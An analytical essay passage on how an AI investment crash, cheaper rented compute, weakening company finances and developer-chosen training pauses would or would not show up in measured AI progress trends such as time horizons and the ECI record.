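People who expect such a crash to slow AI a great deal argue that progress depends heavily on growth in spending. A reader commenting on a post in Benjamin Todd's newsletter argued that computing power and methods have improved exponentially because investment and the number of researchers have grown exponentially, and that a crash would end both kinds of growth. The reader contrasted AI with the iPhone, whose maker, Apple, held over $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

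The estimates of Whitfill and colleagues indicate the rough size of the effect. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and staff 1.6-fold, a hiring freeze alone would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 14%. If budgets also stopped rising, so that compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, the horizon would grow at about a fifth of its former rate. Once the delays had passed, a doubling time of four months would become about 19 months.

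The delays are also the basis of the best counterargument. Todd replied that past investment had already secured much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and new advances could attract investors again in the meantime. The reader was persuaded and no longer expected falling investment and slower progress to reinforce each other as strongly.

Computing power would probably also become cheaper. The owner of a finished data centre loses less by renting it out at a low price than by leaving it empty, as long as the rent covers electricity and staff. If a developer's budget fell by 40% and rents by half, it could rent 20% more computing power than before. Chip makers could cut their prices too. One estimate in the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028* is that removing their profit margins could make data centres 30 to 60% cheaper. But each of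 these savings happens only once, and low rents discourage building new data centres. Surplus computing power could keep research going for a few years, but it could not substitute for a decade of growth in the stock.

The third defence is that the largest companies earn enough from other businesses to keep building. Todd relied on this in his original post but later found it less convincing, because spending had become much larger relative to revenue and debt paid for more of it. Weaker companies were already in trouble in November. Bonds of the neocloud CoreWeave yielded almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI had raised less money than before, on worse terms, and that Nvidia had guaranteed up to $105 billion of its data-centre leases. Nvidia then said it would be "disciplined and selective"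 about such support, according to Croucher. Even Anthropic, which had just raised a record sum by selling shares, acknowledged that it might have to borrow, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

Uneven damage of this kind might hardly show in the measured trends at first. The ECI record and the longest time horizon depend only on the best model, so one well-funded developer could keep both rising while its competitors cut back. Total computing power, the number of new models and the number of companies near the frontier would fall below their previous trends sooner. A steady rise in the ECI record or the longest time horizon would therefore be weak evidence that a crash had done no harm.

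The length of the slump would matter more than the size of the fall in share prices. A year-long fall in orders might not show in the trends, because data centres already under construction would still add compute. If recovery took as long as Krugman expects, the projects begun before the crash would run out, and slower growth in compute would start to affect the models. Nobody can yet tell which of these has begun, because a lasting correction and a passing panic "look alike in real time", as Croucher writes.

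### Pauses in training

Developers' own decisions can also slow the measured trends. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its latest models because of safety problems with its agents, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

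A two-week pause would be too short to detect. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the pause would leave it about 8% below trend, far less than the measurement error. A three-month pause would leave it about 40% below trend. The ECI record would be almost 4 points below a trend of 15 points a year, only slightly more than the error of a single score. Several developers would have to stop for most of a year to produce a clear plateau. When they resumed, the return to the old pace could look like a knee, as it can after a recession.

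If a developer withholds a finished model, public data will have the same gap as if the developer's abilities had stopped growing. If it then releases a later model instead, the record jumps by the progress of both models at once.

Spending figures can help tell a pause from a recession. During a pause, companies keep building data centres and the stock of chips keeps growing, so developers may catch up quickly afterwards. In a recession, orders fall first and progress in models slows later. The two are harder to tell apart if one leads to the other. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that AI and chip shares fell around the world when Anthropic's chief executive called in September for slower AI development and other industry leaders agreed. Chip shares recovered within about a week. If they had not, a slowdown that developers chose for safety could have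 become one that their investors forced on them.
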